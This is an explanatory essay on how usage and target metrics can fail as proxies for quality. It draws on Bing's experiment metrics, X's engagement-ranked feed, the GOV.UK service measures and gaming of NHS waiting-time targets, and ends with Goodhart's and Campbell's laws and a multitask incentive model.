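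## Bing, X and GOV.UK, where use stands for a good service

Facebook gave a post points for each like and comment, whether or not the people who responded were glad to have seen it. Many services likewise treat use as evidence that people are getting something they want. Microsoft's search engine Bing rewarded projects that brought in more searches, X ranks posts by the responses it expects, and the British government requires its online services to report how many people complete them.

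Use is good evidence of quality when people use a service more because it serves them better. But bad service can also produce use. Someone who can't find an answer searches again, someone who reads an insult replies to it, and someone who needs a benefit fills in the form however badly it works. Then the validity condition fails, because the indicator rises while quality stays the same or falls.

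### Worse results, more searches

Microsoft tests changes to Bing with controlled experiments, also called A/B tests. It randomly assigns some users to a changed version of the site and others to the existing one, then compares the two groups. Experimenters call the measure that decides the outcome the *overall evaluation criterion*, and it works as the product's objective function. The tests matter because people are bad at guessing which changes will help. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

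In one Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People who had not found what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these were now more relevant by comparison. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues point out that a team that believed these figures would make the results worse on purpose. They compare the effect to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

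To find out what had gone wrong, they split the total into three parts:

> queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The invented figures below show how the total can rise when people are less satisfied.

| | Good results | Poor results |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9 |
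| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 22,500 |

The number of users does not measure quality in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should usually fall, because people want to find an answer quickly. But queries also fall when people give up, so a decrease is good only if they have finished what they came to do. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. The team made sessions per user a key part of its criterion and advised against judging a change by queries or revenue alone. It would have preferred to count tasks, but could not reliably tell where one ended and the next began.

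The new measure, sessions per user, has the practical drawback that it hardly changes. In *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, Kohavi puts the typical effect of a Bing experiment on it close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per cent. An experiment that appeared to raise it by 2 per cent would be eight standard deviations from the mean, and Kohavi would look for a mistake before believing the result. Queries per user changes more readily, partly because both failed and successful searches affect it.

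Revenue can rise without service getting worse. The textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes a new layout for ad titles that raised Bing's revenue by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience. In the opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other components in its criterion. They warn that optimising for revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its site with advertisements.

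Sessions per user still measures use, and it indicates satisfaction only if dissatisfied people leave. It is plausible that they would leave a search engine with a strong competitor, but they can take longer to do so than an experiment lasts. Linden (2012), who had worked at Amazon, recalled that pop-up advertisements won tests there because they raised short-term revenue. The advertisements stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they were reducing customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

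Sometimes even the count of use is wrong. In another experiment that Kohavi and colleagues describe, extra code slowed Bing slightly whenever someone clicked on a result, yet recorded clicks went up. Browsers often move to the next page before reporting a click, and the delay gave them more time to report it.

### What users do and what they say they want

Users of a feed have no task to complete, so X cannot ask whether they found the answer. Like most social networks, it relies on *revealed preferences*, the wants that people's behaviour implies. *Stated preferences* are the wants that people report when asked. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because answers may not predict what people do, and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. The case for asking is that clicks are quick and often impulsive, and people may regret them on reflection.

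In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of preference agree on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person, the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

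The chronological set accounts for people choosing whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may reflect that choice, but any extra anger in the ranked feed comes from the ranking. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
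| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. The ranked feed also made them feel a little happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. For political tweets, however, the two kinds of preference conflicted. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, but users wanted the political tweets it selected less than the chronological ones.

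An algorithm can influence whom users follow, so even the chronological feed doesn't purely reflect their own choices. Nature Asia reports that, in an experiment Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026, people assigned to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom they followed. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out this kind of long-term influence.

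They also tried ranking by stated preference. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user didn't, and 0 if the user was indifferent, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

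The method may partly explain this side effect. The new feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen half of them. Users might welcome polite posts from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more posts from their own side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general.

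### The posts people argue with

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X promotes with what people say matters to them in life. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A questionnaire measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, achievement and caring. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed the same values.

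X offers a "Following" feed, with posts from the accounts a user follows, and a "For You" feed, which its algorithm ranks. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". They then compared the order in which the algorithm promoted the values with the order in which people ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

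The values in the posts of followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The values the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. This is weak and closer to no relationship than to a reversal, but it means the ranking undid some of the match that users had created. For example, the algorithm promoted tradition and obedience to rules, and demoted caring.

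The likely reason is the choice of actions X learns from. The table shows how well users' values matched those in the posts they responded to and in the posts X promoted.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also use replies to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded responses, yet X had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users, especially Democrats, argue with a post, the algorithm shows them more posts like it, and they argue again.

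The evidence for the mismatch is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. A second study also found that the algorithm suited Republicans better than Democrats, although this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The data on responses cover only 961 actions by 149 people, which would include about 65 replies, and nobody changed the weight on replies to test its effect. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment that changes this weight.

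X has since made a change of this kind. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. Bier said that X had recently multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its former level. If Bier's figure is right, predicted replies were a poor signal mainly for posts from strangers.

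### Why platforms rank by engagement

In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein says platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. The platforms also have a better argument, which is that people with an engagement-ranked feed keep coming back more than people with a chronological one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports strong evidence for this from a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over the next three months.

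In the same experiments, chronological feeds also increased the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The companies' usual rankings used measures of quality as well as predictions of engagement, and the chronological feeds used neither.

These quality measures can also keep people coming back, but the benefit may take a long time to appear. Facebook removed many of them for a randomly chosen group of users. The group was more active than other users after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that resembled tabloid journalism, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, which would have led them to the wrong conclusion in both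 cases.

Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to look beyond clicks, as Bing did when it adopted sessions per user. But returning is weaker evidence of satisfaction on a social network than on a search engine. A person who dislikes X may still return out of habit, or because they can't take their friends and followers to a competitor.

The benefit to users has proved hard to measure directly. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely move such broad measures by more than 0.05 standard deviations. An effect that small could still matter across billions of users, but few companies can run an experiment large enough to detect it.

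### Feeds built on other signals

Many platforms already ask some users about particular posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used the answers in their rankings. Few users are asked, so the platforms have to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Most also let users adjust their own feeds, but only a few per cent do.

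In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a feed that ranks posts by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, as in Facebook's formula, except that the user sets the weights. For someone who gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 points.

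In the first experiment, 141 people saw posts from their own X feeds in two orders, X's and one based on a single value that they held strongly. They picked the order that expressed more of the value 76 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one weight, and 62 per cent if they had changed more. People who could set all 19 weights created orders that were almost unrelated to X's.

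These experiments show that people can steer a feed and notice the difference, but not that they are better off. They also suggest some caution about the Epstein study, because the weights people chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire. People therefore want a feed to reflect their values only up to a point. For example, someone who cares deeply about tradition may still open X to read about football.

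*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested whether people preferred the feeds they had asked for. Among those who were interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from their answers, 29 per cent preferred the ordinary one and 23 per cent had no preference. Those who specified a feed through a structured form were almost evenly divided. The method used to ask people for their preferences can therefore matter as much as asking at all.

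Another approach limits the influence of extreme users and leaves individual preferences alone. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave a lower ranking to toxic posts and posts from people who post extremely often, and a higher ranking to posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

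The engagement feed showed people about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This is better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of X provide, because the researchers built and assigned the feeds themselves. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the feeds made little difference to how people posted, liked or shared over the two months.

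### Asking people is also a measurement

Stated preferences are also indicators, and they too can fail the validity condition. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that people give different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On a five-point scale, most answers are 4 or 5, which makes it hard to separate good posts from excellent ones. The choice of question can also serve the company's interests. Former Facebook employees have said that it adopted "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation, which helped it justify ranking misinformation lower.

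Behaviour also depends on how a company presents the choice. When Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Both figures record what users did, but neither establishes how many people want to see like counts.

A person can also want two things at once. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, they felt their time had been better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Enjoyment and time well spent are both part of being well served, so a platform that measured both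 perfectly would still have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

Giving people what they say they want can also narrow what they see, as the stated-preference feed did on Twitter. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which only reflect people's values back at them would be "a very scary and dark reality", but speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views. If so, a better question might reveal this, because people who are asked about one post at a time can't say what mix they want.

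### Four numbers for every public service

People who use a government service often have no alternative. A driver can't get a licence from a competitor the way a Bing user can switch to Google, so use and repeat use are weak evidence of the service's quality. The Government Digital Service, which was set up to improve the British government's online services, therefore needed other measures. Its *Performance framework* aimed for a consistent set of measures across departments for transactions such as paying tax, registering a birth or claiming a benefit. According to *The history of performance measurement on GOV.UK*, publishing four measures became part of the official standard for services in 2013.

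The government's manual lists the four measures in *Measuring success* and explains how to calculate them in *Measuring cost per transaction*, *Measuring completion rate* and *Measuring digital take-up*.

| Measure | Calculation | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per transaction | Total cost through all channels ÷ completed transactions | The time and money that users spend |
| User satisfaction | Satisfied users as a percentage of users | People who never use the service |
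| Completion rate | Completed online transactions ÷ started online transactions | People who never start, and those who finish but get the wrong outcome |
| Digital take-up | Completed online transactions ÷ transactions through all channels | People who do not apply through any channel |

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and can apply online or by post. The department then closes the postal route. Of the 200 people who would have applied by post, 50 apply online and 150 do not apply at all.

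| | Online and post | Online only |
|---|---|---|
| Start online | 500 | 550 |
| Complete online | 400 | 450 |
| Complete by post | 200 | 0 |
| Never apply | 300 | 450 |
| Completion rate | 80% | 82% |
| Digital take-up | 67% | 100% |
| Total cost | £6,000 | £3,600 |
| Cost per transaction | £10 | £8 |

Completion, take-up and cost all improve, although 150 fewer people apply for money they are entitled to. Satisfaction could also improve if the people who stopped applying were those who found the service hardest to use. None of the calculations includes the number of people entitled to the benefit, so none can show the loss.

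Every completed transaction also counts equally in the figures. If the department wrongly refused 45 of the 450 online applicants, its completion rate would still be 82 per cent. Conversely, someone who learns from the first few questions that they are not entitled, and stops there, lowers the completion rate even though they got a quick and correct answer. Bing found the same ambiguity in queries per session, which can fall because people have succeeded or because they have given up.

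A reader made some of these points in a comment on the Government Digital Service's *Beating performance anxiety* (2013), a blog post about the four measures, objecting that they describe the supplier's output and not the results for citizens. A department could raise digital take-up by making the alternatives difficult or impossible to use, and could lower its cost per transaction by cutting support. The manual adds to the pressure by telling departments they must plan to increase take-up continually. The Scottish Government's *Key metrics* states the assumption behind this: "High take-up means your service is accessible and easy to use." That inference is fair only where people have a good alternative and still choose the online service.

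The measures are still useful for finding faults. If half the people who start a form abandon it, something is probably wrong, and a common definition lets departments see which of their forms have the problem. The calculation rules also prevent some easy ways of misleading people. Cost per transaction includes every channel and the cost of helping people who struggle online, so a department can't make a website look cheap by leaving out the telephone calls it generates. Completion rate includes people who had this help and excludes staff, test users and automated visitors.

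The official guidance *Data you must publish* now calls the four numbers a minimum and tells teams to gather more data to work out whether a service meets its users' needs. The Performance Platform, the website that used to present the figures, survives as a copy that the National Archives made in March 2021. But later targets used similar measures. Civil Service World's *Drive to create ‘great’ government services will measure usability and efficiency* reports a pledge that two-thirds of a group of services would meet a "great" standard by 2025, up from about 15 per cent. The official in charge said the tests included completion rates, satisfaction and the cost of serving people.

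The Department for Business and Trade's *Evaluation and performance analysis strategy and playbook 2024 to 2028* says that understanding a service's social impact requires more than the "simple GDS indicators", and that evaluators must look at what happens outside the service. For a benefit, that would mean finding people who were entitled to it but never applied, and checking a sample of decisions for errors. Both cost more than counting completed forms, because the service does not routinely collect the necessary information.

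## Waiting-time targets in the English health service

One complaint about the GOV.UK measures was that they described the supplier's work and not the results for citizens. Waiting times seem to avoid this objection because patients experience them directly. In the 2000s the British government set limits on how long people in England should wait for National Health Service (NHS) care. It published how well each organisation met them, and managers whose organisations failed could lose their jobs.

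The policy tested the stability condition, which requires the link between a proxy and a goal to hold when people act to improve the proxy. Short waits usually go with good care, but managers under pressure can shorten the recorded wait without improving the care. In England, some of the recorded improvement was false, and efforts to improve the figures harmed some patients. But actual waits also fell, and one of the targets probably saved lives.

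### Stars, headlines and dismissals

Three of the targets matter most here.

| Service | Target |
|---|---|
| Emergency departments | 98 per cent of patients admitted, discharged or transferred within four hours of arrival |
| Ambulances | 75 per cent of "category A" calls, which may be immediately life-threatening, reached within eight minutes |
| Planned hospital treatment | Nobody waiting longer than a maximum that fell in steps from 18 months in 2001 to six months in 2005 |

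The ambulance target dated from 1996, but until 2002 missing it had few consequences. That changed with the *star rating*, an annual score from zero to three stars for each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or ambulances). The score depended mainly on a few "key targets", most of them about waiting. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that in 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

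Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare this regime of "targets and terror" with Soviet production planning. They argue that the regime relied on two assumptions: that the measured part of a service can represent the whole (a form of the completeness condition), and that gaming stays rare. They use *gaming* to mean meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or letting performance slip where no target applies.

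Soviet managers had gamed their targets in three main ways. Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so a sensible factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25 (the *ratchet effect*). A manager already exceeding a uniform target could let output fall to that level (the *threshold effect*). Managers also met quantity targets by neglecting quality (*output distortion*). Giving each factory its own target based on past output weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect.

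### Recorded times just inside the limit

Ambulance response times vary, so the number of calls that crews reach in each successive minute should tail off gradually. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS at the time, examined the records of every English ambulance service and found signs in about a third that staff had "corrected" times of just over eight minutes to just under. Some records had a spike at eight minutes and a sudden drop after it.

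The inspectors tested these breaks by fitting a trend to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes and using it to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services with a significant break, the actual number differed from the prediction by more than chance would explain. An odd shape could also have a cause other than cheating. For example, one service had a spike at every whole minute because its staff often rounded times to the nearest minute.

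Patients also tended to leave emergency departments just before the four-hour limit. This is weaker evidence of false records, because staff can actually finish with a patient after three hours and 55 minutes. Bevan and Hood collected reports of what else hospitals, ambulance services and doctors did to meet their targets.

| Target | Reported response | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance within eight minutes | Moving depots from the countryside to towns | Rural patients |
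| Four hours in the emergency department | Cancelling operations and drafting in staff while the government was measuring | Patients awaiting surgery |
| Four hours in the emergency department | Keeping patients in ambulances outside until the department could see them in time | People who needed those ambulances |
| A hospital bed within 12 hours of emergency admission | Putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds | Patients on the trolleys |
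| An appointment with a family doctor within 48 hours | Refusing to book appointments further ahead | Patients who wanted to plan |
| First appointment at an eye clinic | Cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments | Existing patients, 25 of whom lost their sight over two years |

The eye clinic is the clearest case of serious harm, and its managers did not need to falsify anything. New patients were seeing a doctor sooner, but the target didn't cover patients already under treatment.

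Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and nobody checked it systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was. The partial studies they cite found it in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations. In 2002, auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 trusts and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Faulty memories may explain part of that 19-point gap, but probably not all of it.

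The definition of an emergency was even looser. The share of calls that ambulance services put in category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms chose the category based on whether a crew could arrive in time, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

### England compared with its neighbours

Scotland and Wales had similar health services and also set targets, but their governments did not publish rankings or punish failure in the same way. Bevan and Hamblin used this difference as a natural experiment to judge the ambulance target, which all the countries of the United Kingdom eventually adopted.

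By 2003 ambulances in England as a whole reached 75 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes. None of the other countries reached even 60 per cent in the years for which Bevan and Hamblin had figures. When Wales missed its target, the government lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those too. The Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England, so money alone does not explain its results.

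False records explain only part of England's lead. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections improved a service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while improvements since 1999 were as large as 20 per cent. Inconsistent definitions of a category A call are a bigger worry because they make services hard to compare. However, auditors found that the English rules would have added only 0.6 per cent to the number of category A calls in Wales.

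Within England, services improved where doing so raised their ratings. The table shows how many services met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in the last.

| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
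| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Performance on the less urgent calls stagnated or slipped a little, but it did not collapse.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared how waits for planned treatment changed in England and Scotland, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. The English targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Hospitals gave more patients planned treatment without treating fewer emergencies, and the researchers found no sign that care became worse. Hospitals did suspend or remove some patients from the waiting list, which kept them out of the figures, but the researchers found no evidence that this harmed anyone's health.

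In a second paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper and colleagues (2008) report that the results of the comparison depend on whether they use published or unpublished data. In both datasets, the share of people with long waits fell in England relative to Scotland.

We can't tell from this whether managers were responding to the threat of dismissal or to public embarrassment. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin that suggests embarrassment can be enough to motivate managers. Hospitals whose results the researchers published worked harder to improve than hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. Patients did not desert the hospitals that scored badly, so managers seem to have cared about reputation for its own sake.

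### Whether the four-hour target saved lives

The four-hour target is harder to evaluate, because it covered all of England at once and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead studied the cluster of patients whose visits ended just before the four-hour limit. It used records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. By then the government had lowered the target from 98 to 95 per cent of patients. A hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed over four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

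The researchers first estimated how long patients would have stayed without the target. They counted the patients who left in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out those between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, where they expected the target to matter. They then used the curve to estimate the counts in that gap. Far more patients left just before four hours than the curve predicted, and far fewer afterwards. The target shortened stays in this range by an average of 21 minutes, and by an average of 59 minutes for patients who would otherwise have stayed past the four-hour limit but left before it.

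The effect on deaths takes another step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to the earlier side of the limit should raise the death rate there even if the target does nothing for anyone's health. Let *ρ* be the share of patients in the last hour before the limit who would have left then anyway. If *d*₁ is the death rate such patients would have had without the target, and *d*₂ the rate for those who would have stayed longer, the expected rate is

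> *ρd*₁ + (1 − *ρ*)*d*₂.

Suppose 80 per cent of the patients would have left before the limit anyway, with a death rate of 2.5 per cent, and the other 20 per cent would have left after it, with a rate of 4.5 per cent. The expected rate is 2.9 per cent. If the records show only 2.5 per cent, the target has prevented four deaths per thousand patients. These figures are invented, but the actual death rate within 30 days was also 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14 per cent. After a year the fall was about 3 per cent.

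The method assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found that when many people were close to the limit, new arrivals likely to need more than three hours waited longer, but those likely to leave sooner did not show the same effect. The method also assumes that staff did not choose which patients to hurry. If they had hurried the healthiest of the late group, the target would seem to save lives even if it saved none. The patients they hurried were of typical age and no less likely to have come by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse than average, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate.

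The fall in deaths seems to have come from faster treatment. Doctors also met the target by admitting more people to hospital wards, and many of these admissions involved little extra treatment. But deaths fell most among patients with the diagnoses whose waits fell most, whether or not admissions had risen. Deaths fell for strokes and lung disease, where fast treatment helps, but not for cancer, where an hour makes little difference. The extra admissions raised costs by about 5 per cent, which works out at $43,000 for each year of life saved.

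This is strong evidence that the incentive helped patients inside the department, but it leaves out some of the possible harm. The records measure waiting time from when a patient enters, so they exclude time spent in an ambulance queue outside. The method also compares hospitals with and without the four-hour incentive while holding their staff and computer systems fixed, so it does not measure the effects of the reorganisation that the target brought about.

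### What has become of the two targets

England last met the four-hour target in July 2015, according to a BBC analysis cited in The Spectator's *We don't need targets to know the NHS is failing* (2024). The official standard is still 95 per cent, but the government now sets lower interim goals. The goal for March 2026 was 78 per cent. NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) reports that the NHS reached 77.1 per cent, its best month since July 2021. The figure for April was 76.9 per cent (NHS Providers, 2026). The next goals are 82 per cent in 2026–27 and 85 per cent by 2028–29, according to The PSC's summary of the national plan.

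Very long waits have become much more common. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a record 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million English patients that found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. A four-hour target does little to protect these patients, because anyone who has waited four hours counts as a failure however much longer they wait. The national plan therefore also asks hospitals to reduce 12-hour waits.

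The ambulance target lasted, with changes, until 2017. In 2012 the NHS split category A in two, and by December 2014 crews were reaching only 66 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, as NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2015) records. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* explains the standard that replaced the target, which removes two of the old opportunities for gaming. Services must now reach life-threatening cases in an average of seven minutes, so there is no longer an eight-minute cutoff. The clock also stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives, whereas under the old rules a paramedic on a motorbike could stop it even if the patient needed an ambulance.

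The average response time was seven minutes 46 seconds in March 2026, according to NHS Providers. The Government Analysis Function's *Summary of ambulance response time data in the UK* notes that the countries now use different categories, standards and timing rules, so the comparison between them is hard to repeat.

The long decline in performance since 2015 does not show that the targets stopped influencing managers, because demand has risen and no incentive can give a hospital beds it does not have. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) found that the NHS was missing nine of its eleven official waiting-time targets, and recommended fewer targets, based on how much care the NHS can provide. Public embarrassment probably also motivates managers less when nearly everyone is missing the targets.

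### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The case for the ambulance target began with a statistical relationship between response time and survival. In Scottish records of cardiac arrests, 6 per cent of the patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that 8 per cent would have survived if crews had arrived within eight minutes, and 10 per cent if they had arrived within five. The government therefore expected the target to save up to 1,800 lives a year.

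Write *S* for survival and *T* for the recorded response time. The forecast assumes that the chance of surviving at each recorded time stays the same after the target comes in:

> P(*S* | *T* = *t*, with the target) = P(*S* | *T* = *t*, without it).

This is the stability condition. It can hold if crews really arrive sooner, but it fails if a clerk changes a recorded time from 8:40 to 7:59, because that doesn't improve the patient's chances. In practice the equation need not hold exactly, as long as better figures still go with more survivors.

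The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, while working at the Bank of England. The Bank had relied on a steady relationship between interest rates and money growth, but that relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. This can happen without cheating, and even when the figures stay accurate, because banks and their customers behave differently under a new policy.

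The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes, was more concerned with corruption. Under *Campbell's law*, the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors. The law therefore predicts damage both to the indicator, as with the altered response times, and to the service itself, as with the cancelled appointments at the eye clinic.

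The version of Goodhart's law that people now usually quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is the easiest version to remember but the least accurate, because it makes the failure automatic and complete. Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of a matter of degree. Campbell's wording fits the evidence best. English response times became a worse measure after 2002, but they were still of some use because most of the improvement was real.

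### How rewards draw effort away

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a target can do harm even when the figures are honest. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a stronger reward for a measured task takes effort away from the rest. The best reward is then weaker than it would be if the measured task were the only one, and sometimes the employer should pay only a fixed wage.

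Suppose a hospital has ten hours of doctors' time to divide between its emergency department, where the government measures waits, and follow-up appointments, where it doesn't. Spending *h* hours on either brings patients a benefit of 20*h* − *h*² points, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The managers care about this benefit but also receive *r* points for every hour spent on emergencies, so they do best by giving emergencies 5 + *r*/4 hours, up to the full ten.

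| Reward per emergency hour | Hours (emergency, follow-up) | Benefit from emergency care | Benefit from follow-up | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 12 | 8, 2 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 20 | 10, 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The measured service improves at each step, while patients as a whole do worse. The earlier theorem about goods that a proxy leaves out describes only the end state of such a process, but here the loss grows as the reward gets stronger.

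The result depends on the total effort staying the same. If a reward of 12 points also led the hospital to find four more hours, the managers would spend ten hours on emergencies and four on follow-up. Follow-up care would still fall from 75 points to 64, but the total would rise by 14 points to 164. The target would be worthwhile unless the extra hours cost more than that gain was worth. Something like this may have happened in England, where the targets arrived alongside large increases in funding. It would explain why Propper and colleagues found more planned treatment without any loss of emergency care.

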